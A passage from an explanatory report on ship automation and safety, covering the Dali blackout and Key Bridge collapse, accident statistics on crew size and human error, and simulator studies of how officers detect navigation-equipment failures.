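| Emergency generator | Start within 45 seconds | It took 70 seconds. |
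| Main engine | Stop if cooling-water pressure fell, unless the crew overrode it within six seconds | It stopped eight seconds after the blackout and stayed off. |
| Generators' fuel pumps | Restart by themselves, with a spare pump ready | The crew was using a different pump, which had no spare and stayed off until someone restarted it by hand. |
| Standby generator | Start if the running generators failed | It was supplying power within three seconds of the second blackout, but the electrician again had to close the transformer breakers. |

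The substitute fuel pump caused the second blackout. It was a flushing pump, meant for cleaning old fuel out of the pipes during maintenance. When it stopped, the two running generators ran for about two more minutes on the fuel left in the system. By then the electrician had restored low-voltage power, but the engine's cooling pumps were programmed to wait 45 seconds before restarting. That left about 20 seconds in which the crew might have restarted the main engine before the power failed again.

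The crew had been using the flushing pump since before September 2023. In 2020 the owner had modified the fuel system to meet new pollution limits. The proper pumps were later taken out of use, and old fuel remained in their pipes. A previous chief engineer told investigators that cleaning the pipes would have taken a few days and that he had been too busy to do it. In January 2024 he described the arrangement in an email copied to a technical manager at Synergy Marine, the ship's operator. An inspection report from August 2023 included a photograph of the flushing pump's gauges showing that it was running.

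In port the day before the accident, a crew member had closed an exhaust valve by mistake and stopped the only generator in use. The replacement generator ran for about five minutes before the same pump left it short of fuel, causing a blackout. While restoring power, the electrician switched to the transformer with the loose wire. That transformer had been idle for at least seven months. Changing transformers was normal practice, and nobody on board could have known about the wire.

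Several people had a chance to notice the pump, but the bad wire connection would have been much harder to find. It was one of thousands, and nobody had told the crew how to check them. The crew had inspected the switchboard three days before the accident and reported nothing unusual. The NTSB thought a thermal camera might have shown the connection as a hot spot.

The main engine's shutdown feature was chosen during construction. The first owner had wanted the engine to meet the rules of a classification society that required a shutdown if cooling water failed. The owner then chose another society, which did not require it, and the builder kept the shutdown but let the crew cancel it. The override had a six-second limit and gave the bridge crew little control, because they had just lost their lights and steering.

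The NTSB found that the probable cause was the blackout, which resulted from the badly fitted wire. It found Synergy's oversight of the fuel pumps inadequate, but judged the engineers' response to the first blackout timely. The factors it listed as contributing to the collapse and the deaths included the bridge's lack of protection and the lack of any quick way to warn the workers. The bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had never assessed the bridge's risk from ship strikes. Police had closed the bridge to traffic after a call from the ship's pilot, but nobody told the workers to leave. According to CBS News' *Loose wire on ship may have led to Baltimore Key Bridge collision*, the authority maintained that the ship was solely at fault.

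### The legal claims over the Dali

Within a week of the collapse, Synergy and the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, asked a federal court to cap their liability at about $44 million. They relied on an 1851 law that can limit a shipowner's liability to the value of the ship after the accident plus its freight earnings, unless the owner knew of the fault or was party to it. In October 2024 the two companies agreed to pay the US government nearly $102 million for its emergency response and for clearing the channel. The settlement did not cover Maryland's claim for the bridge or the claims of the workers' families.

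The email about the flushing pump may matter in these cases because it bears on what managers ashore knew. US law bars parties from using an NTSB report as evidence in a suit for damages, so they have to prove such points with other evidence. The FBI boarded the ship in April 2024 as part of a criminal investigation. When the NTSB reported in November 2025, no court had decided the remaining claims and prosecutors had announced no charges. This may have changed since.

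### People and minutes

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had more than 33 hours to find their error but did not know they needed to look. The *Dali*'s crew knew almost at once that the power had failed but had about four minutes to act. Early warnings of such failures are not always dependable. The *Dali*'s crew had none, and the *Viking Sky*'s engineers had them hours ahead, but from gauges they had learned to distrust.

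Both engine rooms were attended. An engineer was on watch on the *Viking Sky*, and the chief engineer arrived about six minutes after the first shutdown. On the *Dali*, company rules for confined waters had put the chief engineer, another engineer and an oiler on duty, and the electrician was with them. The electrician closed the breakers while the engineer went down several decks to restart the pump. More crew could have saved little time on either task, but automatic breakers and the proper pumps would have worked without crew action. A duty engineer asleep in a cabin might not have reached the control room in four minutes.

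Small crews may matter more in the months before a failure than during it. According to the *Dali*'s previous chief engineer, the ship kept relying on a pump that could not restart itself because he did not have a few spare days to change this. But he had a reason to defend his decision, and his account alone is not enough to establish whether a larger crew would have done the work.

Investigators examined these two ships because the outcomes were, or nearly were, catastrophic. At one fault every ten days, the 300 ships in the early study would have had about 11,000 faults a year, nearly all of which were presumably repaired. Thousands of ships now run with unattended engine rooms, and a standby pump that starts on time rarely leads to a public report. Two accidents are therefore too few to establish how often crews fail to recover from a blackout, whether ships with more engineers recover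 faster, or even whether the failures were unusual. While helicopters were lifting passengers off the *Viking Sky*, the cargo ship *Hagland Captain* blacked out about two nautical miles away, and one of the helicopters had to leave to help.

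## What accident statistics show about smaller crews and human error

Accident statistics, unlike casualty investigations, can include ships that arrive safely, so in principle they can show whether ships with smaller crews have more accidents. The National Academies committee that compared crew lists in 1990 also tried to answer this question but could not.

### Losses fell while crews shrank

Between 1970 and 1988 the share of the world's commercial ships lost each year fell from about 0.65 to 0.32 per cent. For American ships it fell from about 0.4 to 0.1 per cent. Injuries to American deep-sea crews fell by more than 40 per cent, from about 0.45 to 0.25 a year for each person at sea. Over the same two decades the average American crew shrank from the low thirties to the low twenties, and crews in many foreign fleets shrank to the high teens.

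Losses did not visibly rise as crews shrank, but this does not show that smaller crews had no effect, because equipment also improved and governments tightened the rules and inspected more. The number of tankers lost each year halved after the late 1970s, and the committee thought this might be partly due to an IMO requirement to fill crude tankers' tanks with inert gas, which prevents explosions. If such improvements alone would have cut losses by 55 per cent, and smaller crews had then raised the remaining losses by a tenth, the total would still have fallen by about half, as it did.

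The committee concluded that it had been "unable to establish a causal relationship" between crew size and safety. Maritime Reporter's *Study Finds No Causal Link Between Crew Size And Maritime Safety* (1991) described this correctly in the text, but its headline presented a lack of evidence as a finding that no link existed.

People in the industry also disagreed. Many of the union representatives who spoke to the committee thought that safety had deteriorated, and pointed to longer hours, poor maintenance and fewer chances to learn on the job. Most of the operators thought it had improved. The national trend supported the operators' view, but it did not show whether the same ships would have been safer with crews of 30.

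### Why the committee could not separate the causes

The Coast Guard's accident form had a space for the number of people on board, but the Coast Guard did not copy the number into its casualty or pollution databases. The committee went through the original reports and found that more than a quarter gave no crew number. Lloyd's Register, which kept worldwide records, did not collect crew sizes. The Marine Index Bureau, a private agency that gathered injury reports, had its members' crew sizes for billing but guaranteed the members anonymity.

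The committee then picked out by hand 20 American tankers and tug-barge units with crews of 20 or fewer, and collected the spills and breakdowns they had reported between 1975 and 1987. But it could not find out how many vessels of these types had used American waters, so it had no normal rate for comparison.

The committee also looked up 51 ships belonging to eight foreign companies that were said to use small crews. The ships had reported 13 accidents over 448 ship-years (a ship-year is one ship in service for one year), or about 0.03 per ship-year, roughly a tenth of the rate among the American vessels. The committee did not conclude that the foreign ships were ten times safer, because it suspected that some had been out of service for part of the period, or that owners reported fewer of the accidents that happened far from American waters.

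Even complete accident counts have to be adjusted for exposure, meaning how much a ship operates, because a ship that sails more has more chances to have an accident. The committee found no agreed way to measure exposure. Earlier studies had used port calls, tons of cargo delivered and ton-miles (one ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). For tankers, the choice of measure reversed the result. Larger tankers had more accidents and spills per port call than smaller ones, but fewer per ton of oil delivered, since larger tankers need fewer trips to deliver the same amount.

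### Sixteen container ships

The committee thought the fairest test was to compare similar ships within one company, or the same ships before and after a crew reduction, because the management and the trade would stay much the same. It found one example that it called excellent, though limited. A large operator had reduced the crews of 16 container ships from 34 to 21 and counted injuries the same way throughout. The yearly injury rate per crew member was virtually the same in the three years after the change as in the three years before.

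The size of the improvement depends on whether injuries are counted per ship or per person. The committee did not publish the company's actual rate, but at the American average of the late 1980s, 0.25 injuries per person per year, a crew of 34 would have 8.5 injuries a year and a crew of 21 would have 5.25. Across the fleet of 16 ships, injuries would fall from 136 a year to 84. The fall would be 38 per cent at any rate, provided the rate per person stayed the same. Each of the remaining 21 people would be as likely to get hurt as before, so the company could truthfully announce a large improvement even though, as the union could point out, nobody on board was any safer.

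The ships would still have 52 fewer injuries a year. Whether injuries fell overall depends on what happened to the 13 people who left each ship, because they may have taken jobs on other ships or ashore that carried their own risks.

Other factors make the steady injury rate harder to interpret. American seafarers' injury rates were falling in general, so a company whose rate stayed flat may have missed out on that improvement. The rate was also per person, not per hour, so if smaller crews worked longer days, their risk per hour had fallen. The committee found little information on whether hours had risen or fallen as crews shrank. The figures also cover only injuries, so they don't measure whether ships became more likely to run aground.

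Another operator, which the study calls Company B, supplied figures for 15 years in which its average crew fell from 30 to 21. Injuries per million hours worked fell by 50 per cent. Injuries per ship fell by 65 per cent, partly because each ship had 30 per cent fewer people aboard to get hurt. Oil spills per ship fell by 45 per cent. At Company A, injuries and deaths also fell as crews got smaller, but accidents to the ships showed no trend, averaging 0.53 per ship each year.

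The companies all chose to share their records, and one whose smaller crews had done badly might have been less willing to. The three companies' figures are moderate evidence that a well-run company could cut its crews without more injuries, but very weak evidence about the rest of the world's ships.

The industry-wide figures have the same problem with denominators. All but the last row below come from the National Academies. The last row, on the contractors who build and service offshore installations, comes from MarineLink's *Offshore Safety* (2026).

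| Record | A measure that improved | A measure that did not improve, or improved less |
|---|---|---|
| World shipping losses, 1970 to 1988 | Share of ships lost: down about 50 per cent | Share of tonnage lost: down about 20 per cent |
| American tankers, 1970 to 1986 | Accidents per ton of capacity: down about 50 per cent | Accidents per ship: fairly steady at about one a year |
| Oil spills from vessels in American waters, 1975 to 1989 | Number of spills: falling | Volume spilled: no great change, with large swings between years |
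| Offshore contractors, 2024 to 2025 | Recordable injuries per hour worked: down 11 per cent | Deaths: up from three to seven |

Each of these measures is valid but incomplete. One very large spill can outweigh hundreds of small ones, and a campaign that stops the small ones may do nothing to prevent a large one. Contractor deaths are so few that a rise of four could be chance, though the contractors' trade association treated it as a warning that injury rates alone no longer gave a full picture.

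### Losses and incidents up to 2025

Ship losses have continued to fall. *Safety and Shipping Review 2026* (2026), by the large marine insurer Allianz Commercial, reports that total losses among ships over 100 gross tonnage fell 37 per cent, from 555 in the five years to 2020 to 350 in the five years to 2025. It had recorded 43 losses for 2025 by its publication in June 2026. All reported incidents fell by about 16 per cent in a year, from 3,353 to 2,818.

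Machinery damage or failure accounted for 1,505 incidents in 2025, more than half the total. Collisions came next with 260, followed by fires and explosions with 218. Ships more than 20 years old were involved in over half of all incidents. Allianz Commercial credits the long fall in losses to regulation, better ship design and technology, and better risk management. That explanation is plausible, but the totals are not enough to test it. The counts are also not adjusted for fleet size or distance sailed.

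The European Maritime Safety Agency's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* (2025) gives an accident rate that accounts for fleet size. The agency collects reports from the 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway. In 2024 it counted 131 involvements in accidents for every thousand ships under their flags, equal to the average for the decade. The most serious accidents became rarer, however, falling from a peak of 106 in 2018 to 51 in 2024. Better hulls, tugs and rescue services could reduce the number of ships lost without reducing the number that get into trouble, even if nobody on the bridge or in the engine room did anything differently.

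Dividing by the number of ships is still a rough way to measure exposure. Passenger ships had a rate of 247 in 2024, against 147 for cargo ships, but many passenger ships are ferries that enter and leave harbour several times a day. Fishing vessels had one of the lowest rates of reported accidents but made up about 60 per cent of the ships lost, which suggests that their crews seldom report less serious accidents. EMSA has said it would expect more reports of close calls than of casualties, but it receives far fewer. A rise in the figures may therefore mean that people are reporting more honestly.

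Accident trends also depend on the base year. Deaths on EU-registered ships rose by nearly half, from 15 in 2024 to 22 in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-registered ships saw 22 fatalities in 2025, deaths rise globally* (2026), but the 2025 figure was still below the 2021 to 2025 average of 27 a year.

The 1990 committee asked governments to record the size and organisation of every vessel's crew. Thirty-five years later, the EMSA overview sorts accidents by severity, ship type, sea area and stage of the voyage, but not by crew size.

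### What the European percentages count

The claim that human error causes most accidents at sea usually comes with a percentage. Three of the best-known recent figures, 64.5, 50.5 and 78.8 per cent, come from the 2025 edition of EMSA's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents*, which covers 2015 to 2024. EMSA revises its figures each year as countries update old cases, and it published the 2026 edition in October 2026.

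For each accident, European investigators first identify one or more accident events, such as a human action or an equipment failure. They then assign each event any number of contributing factors from a list of 185, which is grouped into human behaviour, environment, rules and training, and tools and equipment.

| Figure | What EMSA counted |
|---|---|
| 57.7 per cent | The share of accident events that were human actions |
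| 64.5 per cent | The share of contributing factors attached to those human actions |
| 50.5 per cent | The share of contributing factors that were human behaviour, whatever kind of event they were attached to |
| 78.8 per cent | The share of contributing factors that met either of the last two conditions |

The largest figure combines the two before it. Human behaviour accounted for 54.5 per cent of the factors attached to human actions, so about 35 per cent of all factors (54.5 per cent of 64.5) fell into both groups. Adding 64.5 and 50.5 and subtracting this overlap gives about 80 per cent, within roughly a point of the published figure.

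None of the three figures is a share of accidents. The overview's executive summary describes 64.5 per cent as a share of accident events and 78.8 per cent as the share of investigated casualties that involved the human element, but its detailed section shows that both are shares of contributing factors.

The share of factors that are human can differ widely from the share of accidents that involve a human factor. If investigators found ten factors behind a collision, nine of them human, and a single mechanical factor behind an engine failure, 82 per cent of the factors would be human but only half of the accidents would involve a human factor. If instead every accident had one human factor and four mechanical ones, 20 per cent of the factors would be human but every accident would involve one. The 78.8 per cent figure therefore does not show what share of accidents involved a human factor.

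The percentages are also based on a small and unrepresentative group of accidents. According to the executive summary, they come from safety investigations, and European authorities opened only 1,123 of those during a decade with 26,751 reported casualties and incidents, or about 4 per cent. The law requires authorities to investigate very serious casualties and lets them decide whether to investigate serious ones, so few minor accidents are included. The number of new investigations has fallen every year since 2018, to 60 in 2024.

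The human behaviour behind an accident may also be that of office staff ashore, and the scheme has a separate heading for shore management. Each factor counts once, whether it is a tired officer's slip or a badly designed alarm, so the totals do not measure importance. EMSA notes that human behaviour was the leading category "in number and not necessarily in contribution".

Investigators classed 55.7 per cent of the contributing factors in equipment failures as human behaviour, slightly more than the share for events they classed as human actions. This makes sense, since people design, fit and maintain equipment. On the *Dali*, an investigator using the scheme could class the loose wire as an equipment failure and the technician's misplaced label as the human behaviour behind it. This also explains how the insurer's table can attribute more than half of all incidents to machinery while the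 European table shows a human element in nearly four fifths of contributing factors. The insurer's table records what broke or what the ship hit, and the European one records the reasons investigators found. Human behaviour accounts for most of the contributing factors in both equipment failures and mistakes, so an owner cannot use the category to decide whether to spend money on people or on machines.

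### How the person left watching becomes the cause

Automation makes a human cause easier to find, even if people behave no worse than before. When an officer worked out the ship's position by hand, an accident could begin with that officer misreading a bearing. When a receiver supplies the position, an accident may begin with a bad cable or a setting that someone chose months earlier. The remaining job of the officer of the watch is to catch such failures, so nearly every failure that ends in a casualty also involves someone who did not catch it.

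The watch officer is also the easiest person to find, having been on the bridge. The officer probably appears on the voice recording and will give a statement within days. The programmer who left out a warning may have worked for a company that no longer exists, and made that decision years earlier, along with thousands of others that caused no harm. European investigators classed 70 per cent of all contributing factors as shipboard operation. That figure must partly reflect where the problems were and partly where investigators were able to look.

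Accident statistics, like investigations of single accidents, largely omit the failures that watchkeepers catch. A finding that human factors lie behind most accidents therefore does not show whether removing the humans would cause more accidents.

The percentage of accidents attributed to human error can also rise without anybody making more mistakes. A fleet might have 100 accidents a year, 60 from human actions and 40 from equipment failures. If better machinery prevents 30 of the equipment failures, 70 accidents remain and the human share rises from 60 to 86 per cent. The higher percentage could be misread as a growing problem with human error, although the ships are safer and the crews are no worse.

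What investigators record depends on what their forms and training prompt them to look for. In 1990 the National Academies found that Coast Guard casualty reports rarely mentioned fatigue, although both seafarers and managers named it as their most common worry. The committee had reason to believe that the reporting procedures failed to capture it. If an exhausted officer missed a light, the report would have recorded the missed light but not the exhaustion. Fatigue is the most obvious way a smaller crew might cause accidents, so this gap bears directly on the committee's question.

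The way accidents are classified tends to shape the remedies. Of the 2,426 safety recommendations and actions that European authorities recorded over the decade, 43.6 per cent concerned procedures on ships, 22.7 per cent human factors (mainly training, skills and experience) and 14.7 per cent ship structure and equipment. The difference may be partly because new procedures are cheaper and quicker to introduce than new equipment.

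Not every human cause is an artefact. The officers of the *Verity* and the *Polesie* seem to have understood their equipment and kept a poor watch anyway. The percentages are good evidence that people's actions played some part in most serious accidents, as one would expect in an industry that people run, but they don't show that the watch officer was the person who could most easily have prevented those accidents.

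### Whether electronic charts reduced groundings

The obvious statistical test of bridge automation is whether ships ran aground less often once they had ECDIS. Published totals do not settle this, because EMSA does not sort casualties by bridge equipment or crew size. However, IMO phased in the requirement, which makes a comparison possible. Existing dry cargo ships of 50,000 gross tonnage or more had to start fitting ECDIS in 2016, two years before those of 10,000 to 20,000. A researcher could compare groundings per mile sailed in both groups before 2016 and from 2016 to 2018, to see whether the larger ships improved more. Changes that affected both groups equally, such as better weather forecasts, would cancel out.

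Using the ECDIS deadline to measure the effect of electronic charts has two main difficulties. Many owners had fitted ECDIS long before they had to, so the deadline separates late adopters from even later ones rather than ships with electronic charts from ships without. The *CFL Performer*, for example, was already navigating with ECDIS in 2008. Officers' training in ECDIS also became compulsory in the same decade, which would make it hard to distinguish the effect of the equipment from that of the training.

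The other difficulty is that groundings are rare. Suppose a size class has 2,000 ships and one in 200 runs aground each year, for a total of ten groundings. If ECDIS prevented a fifth of them, the class would have eight. Chance alone commonly moves a count of ten up or down by three, so two years of data could easily hide a worthwhile improvement or an equally large harm.

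## What simulator experiments found about automated bridges

A bridge simulator is a room fitted out like a ship's bridge, with screens in place of windows and a computer model of the ship. Researchers can send many officers through the same strait in the same weather and change only the equipment, or make equipment fail on purpose and count how many notice.

### Better navigation while the equipment works

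In the 1980s shipowners wanted to know whether one officer on an automated bridge could do the work of two on a conventional one. In *The Ship's Wheelhouse of the Nineties*, Schuffel, Boer and van Breda (1989) tested this in a simulator while governments were deciding whether to allow one-officer bridges. Participants did a continuous memory task while they navigated. People do worse on such a task the more attention the ship demands, so it measures mental workload. The lone officer with linked instruments did as well on the memory task as the two-person crew and navigated more accurately.

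In *Human Factors Plan for Maritime Safety*, a research review for the U.S. Coast Guard, Lee and Sanquist (1993) objected that the test covered only normal operation, and that in an emergency the lone officer might have to do much more by hand and become overloaded. The Dutch researchers had also sorted 100 real accidents by the kind of task involved and claimed that the new bridge would have prevented accidents, but Lee and Sanquist found no support for this claim.

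Other experiments in the 1980s left the same gap. Kristiansen, Rensvik and Mathisen reported in 1989 that workload was 35 per cent lower on an integrated bridge than on a standard one during busy periods, but no different during quiet ones. In 1987, Sablowski and Froese varied instrument failures, watch size and bridge type, which was close to the test regulators needed. According to Lee and Sanquist, however, Sablowski and Froese did not describe how watch size or bridge design affected workload.

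The Norwegian navy had a similar interest when it began replacing its fast patrol boats with a new class that needed a different crew size. Gould (2009), in *Faster, better, safer?*, had 20 naval cadets navigate 50-nautical-mile courses at high speed, using either ECDIS or paper charts. The cadets with ECDIS kept to their course better, and the difference was statistically significant. Both groups rated their workload about the same. Heart and skin measurements suggested more strain with paper charts, but those differences were not statistically significant.

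The ECDIS cadets also talked less on the bridge. This could be a gain, since nobody has to call out bearings for someone else to plot, but colleagues could also miss errors they would have caught by hearing the bearings read aloud. Gould's experiment measured how much the cadets talked, which isn't enough to show whether the change helped or hurt.

Track-keeping is a doubtful measure of safety. An officer who leaves the planned line to give another ship more room may be safer but gets a worse score. When planning their comparison of traditional and integrated bridges in *Fairway Navigation Observing Safety-Related Performance in a Bridge Simulator*, Nilsson, Lützhöft and Garling (2008) decided not to rely on track-keeping and chose to have experts rate each crew against the accepted rules and procedures.

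Officers may also leave less room when they have better instruments. In a 1980 experiment by Hayes and Wald, set in a congested harbour, computerised collision-avoidance displays led to fewer collisions and close calls than ordinary radar, but also to "bolder" evasive manoeuvres. Lee and Sanquist saw a tendency towards riskier ship handling across the research on navigation aids. Hayes and Wald's result still favours the displays, because fewer collisions are what matters, but they had restricted the other information that participants could use.

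### What officers know about the situation

Some experiments measure what officers understand instead of how well the ship keeps to its track. Researchers call this understanding situation awareness, and it consists of noticing what is nearby, grasping what it means and predicting what will happen next. They usually test it by freezing the simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking questions such as how close another ship will pass.

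Motz, Dalinger and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Traditional and Integrated Bridge Design with SAGAT*, tested 26 experienced mariners this way. Each took a ship through four crowded scenarios in the English Channel and off Singapore, in clear weather and in fog, on a traditional bridge and on an integrated one that combined radar, chart and traffic data. In fog, they answered significantly more questions correctly on the integrated bridge. In clear weather, when they could look out of the window, scores were about the same on both bridges. Workload did not differ significantly. An instructor playing the master refused any order that would have disrupted the scenario, so the experiment could not show whether better knowledge led to fewer accidents.

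Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, found the opposite effect for a different kind of automation. They had 16 students with no boating licence take a small cargo ship through a Danish fjord, once steering by hand and once with an autopilot following the route. The students knew less about the situation with the autopilot on. They did worst on questions about how far away the next turning point was and how the ship would turn there, and they also lost track of how many vessels were close by. They were better at describing buildings on the shore. Apparently the autopilot freed them to look around, and they looked at things that did not matter for navigation.

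Part of this result follows from the task itself. A person steering by hand has to know where the next turn is, while someone with an autopilot can look it up on the chart when needed. The lower score for nearby vessels is more worrying because the autopilot did nothing to avoid them. Müller-Plath and colleagues also gave half the students extra tasks, and the autopilot did not offset the added workload.

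The two results are compatible because the integrated bridge gathered information for officers who still had to decide what to do with it, whereas the autopilot took over the steering that had kept the students informed. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experiment with 30 people on a control task unrelated to ships, reports the same distinction. Automation that carried out decisions helped most in normal operation, but people who no longer carried them out themselves recovered worse when the automation failed.

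### When the satellite position disappears

Pipchenko, Burenkov and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Weak Links in the ECDIS*, tested how 105 deck officers at the maritime academy in Odesa recovered from a satellite receiver failure. The officers averaged almost 22 years at sea, and all had completed the compulsory ECDIS course. Each had to take a 236-metre car carrier eastbound through the Singapore Strait by day, in good visibility. A few minutes into the exercise, both satellite receivers failed without warning. The ship's position, course and speed over the ground disappeared from the display, and the ship's symbol stopped moving. Radar and the ECDIS dead reckoning function still worked.

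On the first attempt, 88 per cent did not notice until the last moment. After about 15 minutes, most of them passed too close to a hazard called Batu Berhanti, and some ran aground. Those who failed tried again.

| Outcome | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grounding | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Near miss | 89 | 10 | 2 |
| Safe passage | 12 | 81 | 10 |
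| Officers taking part | 105 | 93 | 12 |

The figures reported by Pipchenko and colleagues are too weak to support their conclusion that losing the satellite position makes a grounding dramatically more likely for officers of every rank. On the first attempt, three of the 105 officers ran aground and one hit another ship, and there were two more collisions on the second. The experiment included no run with the receivers working, so it cannot show how many officers would have passed just as close to the hazard anyway. The published outcomes also do not separate masters from junior officers. Nearly nine in ten experienced officers kept navigating by a display that no longer showed where they were, and this rate of late detection is still strong evidence because it does not depend on a comparison.

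The Odesa result is also harsher than the *Royal Majesty* case would suggest. That ship's receiver kept supplying plausible positions, whereas in Odesa the figures vanished. Bainbridge had recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, and this failure was fairly obvious, but only to someone looking at the right part of the screen.

Of the 93 officers who tried again, now knowing that the satellite position would fail, 81 got through safely. Unless the instructors coached them between attempts, which Pipchenko and colleagues do not mention, most seem to have had enough skill to navigate without it and to have failed the first time because they had no reason to check it. Two officers failed all three attempts and could not use ECDIS at all without a satellite position.

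### When the compass drifts

A slow failure is harder to catch than a sudden one. *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era*, a 2025 study from Newcastle University, tested 30 qualified officers and 30 cadets, each with at least a year at sea. They stood a 30-minute watch with paperwork to fill in while the autopilot steered due west. After twelve and a half minutes, the gyrocompass guiding the autopilot began to drift by one degree a minute. The autopilot turned the ship to match, so the main heading display stayed at 270 degrees while the true heading swung towards 253. A second gyrocompass showed the correct heading throughout.

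Nine of the 60 participants recognised the fault unaided. Another nine recognised it after an alarm warned, five minutes before the end of the exercise, that the ship was too far off its track. The other 42 never recognised it. Routine alarms had been sounding every five minutes to make the bridge more realistic, which may have led participants to disregard the off-track alarm.

Only eight people (13 per cent) switched the autopilot to the working compass, which would have put the ship back under proper control. Three of them completed every step of the researchers' stricter standard for a full diagnosis, the last of which was to ask the engine crew to test the steering gear.

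Before the exercise, each participant watched one of two five-minute training videos. One explained the equipment (autopilot, ECDIS and radar), and the other explained how people come to trust machines too much and how to guard against it. Half of those who saw the video about trust recognised the fault, compared with a tenth of those who saw the technical one, and the kind of video mattered more than rank. The result is encouraging for trainers but probably overstates what a course could do, because participants went straight from the video to the simulator and half of them had just been warned against trusting automation too much. Nobody tested them a week later, and there was no comparison group without a video.

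The participants also answered questions afterwards about their ship's speed and heading, the traffic and the alarms. Those who had missed the fault scored slightly better than those who had caught it, though the difference could be due to chance. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments that used awareness questions to measure safety, because an officer can accurately describe the displays without suspecting that one of them is wrong.

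### Two halves of a comparison

Together the experiments suggest that automation improves navigation while it works and that officers are poor at noticing when it stops working. In the ship studies, however, these two findings come from different experiments.

| Experiment | Compared with less automation? | Did equipment fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Schuffel and colleagues, one-person bridge | Yes, a conventional two-person bridge | No |
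| Gould, cadets | Yes, paper charts | No |
| Motz and colleagues | Yes, a traditional bridge | No |
| Müller-Plath and colleagues | Yes, steering by hand | No |
| Pipchenko and colleagues | No | Yes, satellite position |
| Newcastle University | No | Yes, gyrocompass |

The experiments with failures show that officers on modern bridges miss a lot, but they don't show whether officers on older bridges would have missed less. A helmsman steering by hand would also have followed a drifting gyrocompass unless someone compared it with the magnetic compass. The non-maritime experiment with 30 people is better designed to test this because it compared several levels of automation and made them fail.

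Whether automation makes passages safer overall depends partly on how often equipment fails, which a simulator cannot measure because the experimenter sets the failure rate. As an invented example, suppose officers using older methods make 10 dangerous errors in every 1,000 passages, and automation halves that to five. If the satellite position fails once in 1,000 passages and officers miss nine failures in ten, the total with automation is 5.9, well below 10. If it fails 10 times in 1,000 and officers miss the same share, the total is 14, and the older methods are safer.

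### What a simulator leaves out

Simulator runs are short, and participants expect something to happen. Nilsson and colleagues noted in advance that their scenarios would last about an hour, that critical events would come far more often than at sea, that people might feel it was "not for real", and that volunteers might be keener than the average officer. The Newcastle researchers expected people to be more alert in a simulator than on a ship, so even fewer might catch the same fault at sea. But officers might also be more likely to catch it at sea. Someone handed a workbook at the start of a test may think that completing it is the test. On a real ship, the next officer to take the watch might find the fault, and 21 people in Newcastle had at least written in the log that something was wrong.

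The most serious omission from simulator experiments is months of routine. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had learned from long experience that short losses of signal did not matter, and a half-hour exercise cannot teach that. Participants also face no commercial pressure, such as a tide to catch, as the master of the *CFL Performer* had, or a manager waiting ashore.

Gould tested fatigue, though on only five navigators. Each stayed awake for 60 hours in two separate weeks and sailed ten simulated routes of 55 minutes, using ECDIS in one week and a conventional method in the other. They navigated better with ECDIS, and lack of sleep made little difference to their accuracy with either method. But after 52 hours, recordings of their brain activity showed more episodes of sleep with ECDIS, and their bodies were less aroused with it throughout. They also slowed down more when they were sleepy,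 which may have helped to keep their tracks accurate. With so few people this is weak evidence, but it shows how a navigator can be nodding off while the ship keeps a good track. Workload was higher with ECDIS, contrary to the result of the cadet experiment.

### Whether officers have lost their skills

Pipchenko and colleagues wrote that officers' skill in navigating by radar and by eye had begun to degrade because satellite positioning is so reliable. They inferred this from poor results in the exercise and did not measure it. To measure a decline, researchers would have to test the same officers some years apart, or compare officers who still practise the old methods with similar officers who do not. The experiments described here did neither. Gould's cadets were still in training, and Müller-Plath's students had no professional skills that could have declined.

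The closest evidence comes from a larger set of tests by the Odesa instructors, who had 875 officers plan a short route on ECDIS between 2018 and 2020. Second officers, who plan passages as part of their job, made the fewest errors. Masters and chief officers had trouble with the software, while third officers handled it well but were poor at judging whether a route was safe. Officers of every rank misread the symbols for hazards. The results fit the idea that people keep the skills they use, but the ranks also differ in age, training and years at sea. A master who struggles with new software may never have had the skill.

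Simulator experiments give fairly good evidence that automation can weaken an operator's sense of the current situation, one of the losses Bainbridge described. Officers with decades of experience failed to notice that they had lost their position, and students using autopilot lost track of nearby ships within minutes. Loss of skill is still mostly an assumption, and the success of officers in Odesa as soon as they knew what to expect is some evidence against it.

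## What interviews, observation and surveys on board found

Simulators cannot reproduce months of routine at sea, so some researchers have sailed with crews, interviewed them or surveyed them. Their work shows which equipment officers trust and which alarms they silence on ordinary voyages that investigators would not otherwise examine.

### A computer-run tanker in 1973

In May and June 1973 the Swedish tanker *Sea Serpent* sailed from Trinidad to Cape Town with a crew of 36 and observers who spent three weeks on board. A central computer steered, navigated and passed the bridge's orders to the engine. The engine room was unattended at night, at weekends and on holidays.

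The crew liked it. The engineers worked a 45-hour week, and the bridge officers, who still stood watches, envied their free evenings. All the watch officers expected that ships would one day sail with nobody on the bridge. Other ships had the same division between departments. According to the National Academies' *Managing the Human Factors Aspects of Change*, a chapter of the 1990 crew-size study, engineers on day work were more satisfied, while the deck officers who had once worked the same hours felt increasingly alienated.

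The *Sea Serpent*'s officers also trusted the computer completely. They took five sights of the sun or stars all voyage, and did not check the satellite positions while the system was working normally. They had some reason to trust it, since the manufacturer reported that four ships with such systems had lost only 100 hours to repairs in 46,000 hours of running. But when a satellite position disagreed with its dead reckoning, the computer moved its estimate towards the satellite's, but moved it less the larger the disagreement was, so it left large errors uncorrected. The officers did not have the equations, and worried about how helpless they would be if something went wrong.

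The company trained the first crew of its first computerised ship thoroughly, but most of them soon left for better jobs ashore. Later crews had three or four hours of lectures, and most replacements had no formal training.

The engineers knew their plant much better. They tested its alarms and safety circuits at fixed intervals of between 14 days and a year. The chief engineer thought fewer people could run the machinery, but he needed the 11 in his department for maintenance, tests and repairs. The *Sea Serpent* is good evidence that a crew could live comfortably with an unattended engine room, but this crew had kept its maintenance staff.

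### What the unions told the crew-size study

By 1989 many ships no longer carried those people either. One Exxon ship had 45 people in 1962 and 21 in 1989, according to crew lists given to the National Academies committee. The committee invited 19 labour organisations to describe the effects of smaller crews, and nine accepted. The National Academies' *Information from Labor Unions* prints extracts from their evidence.

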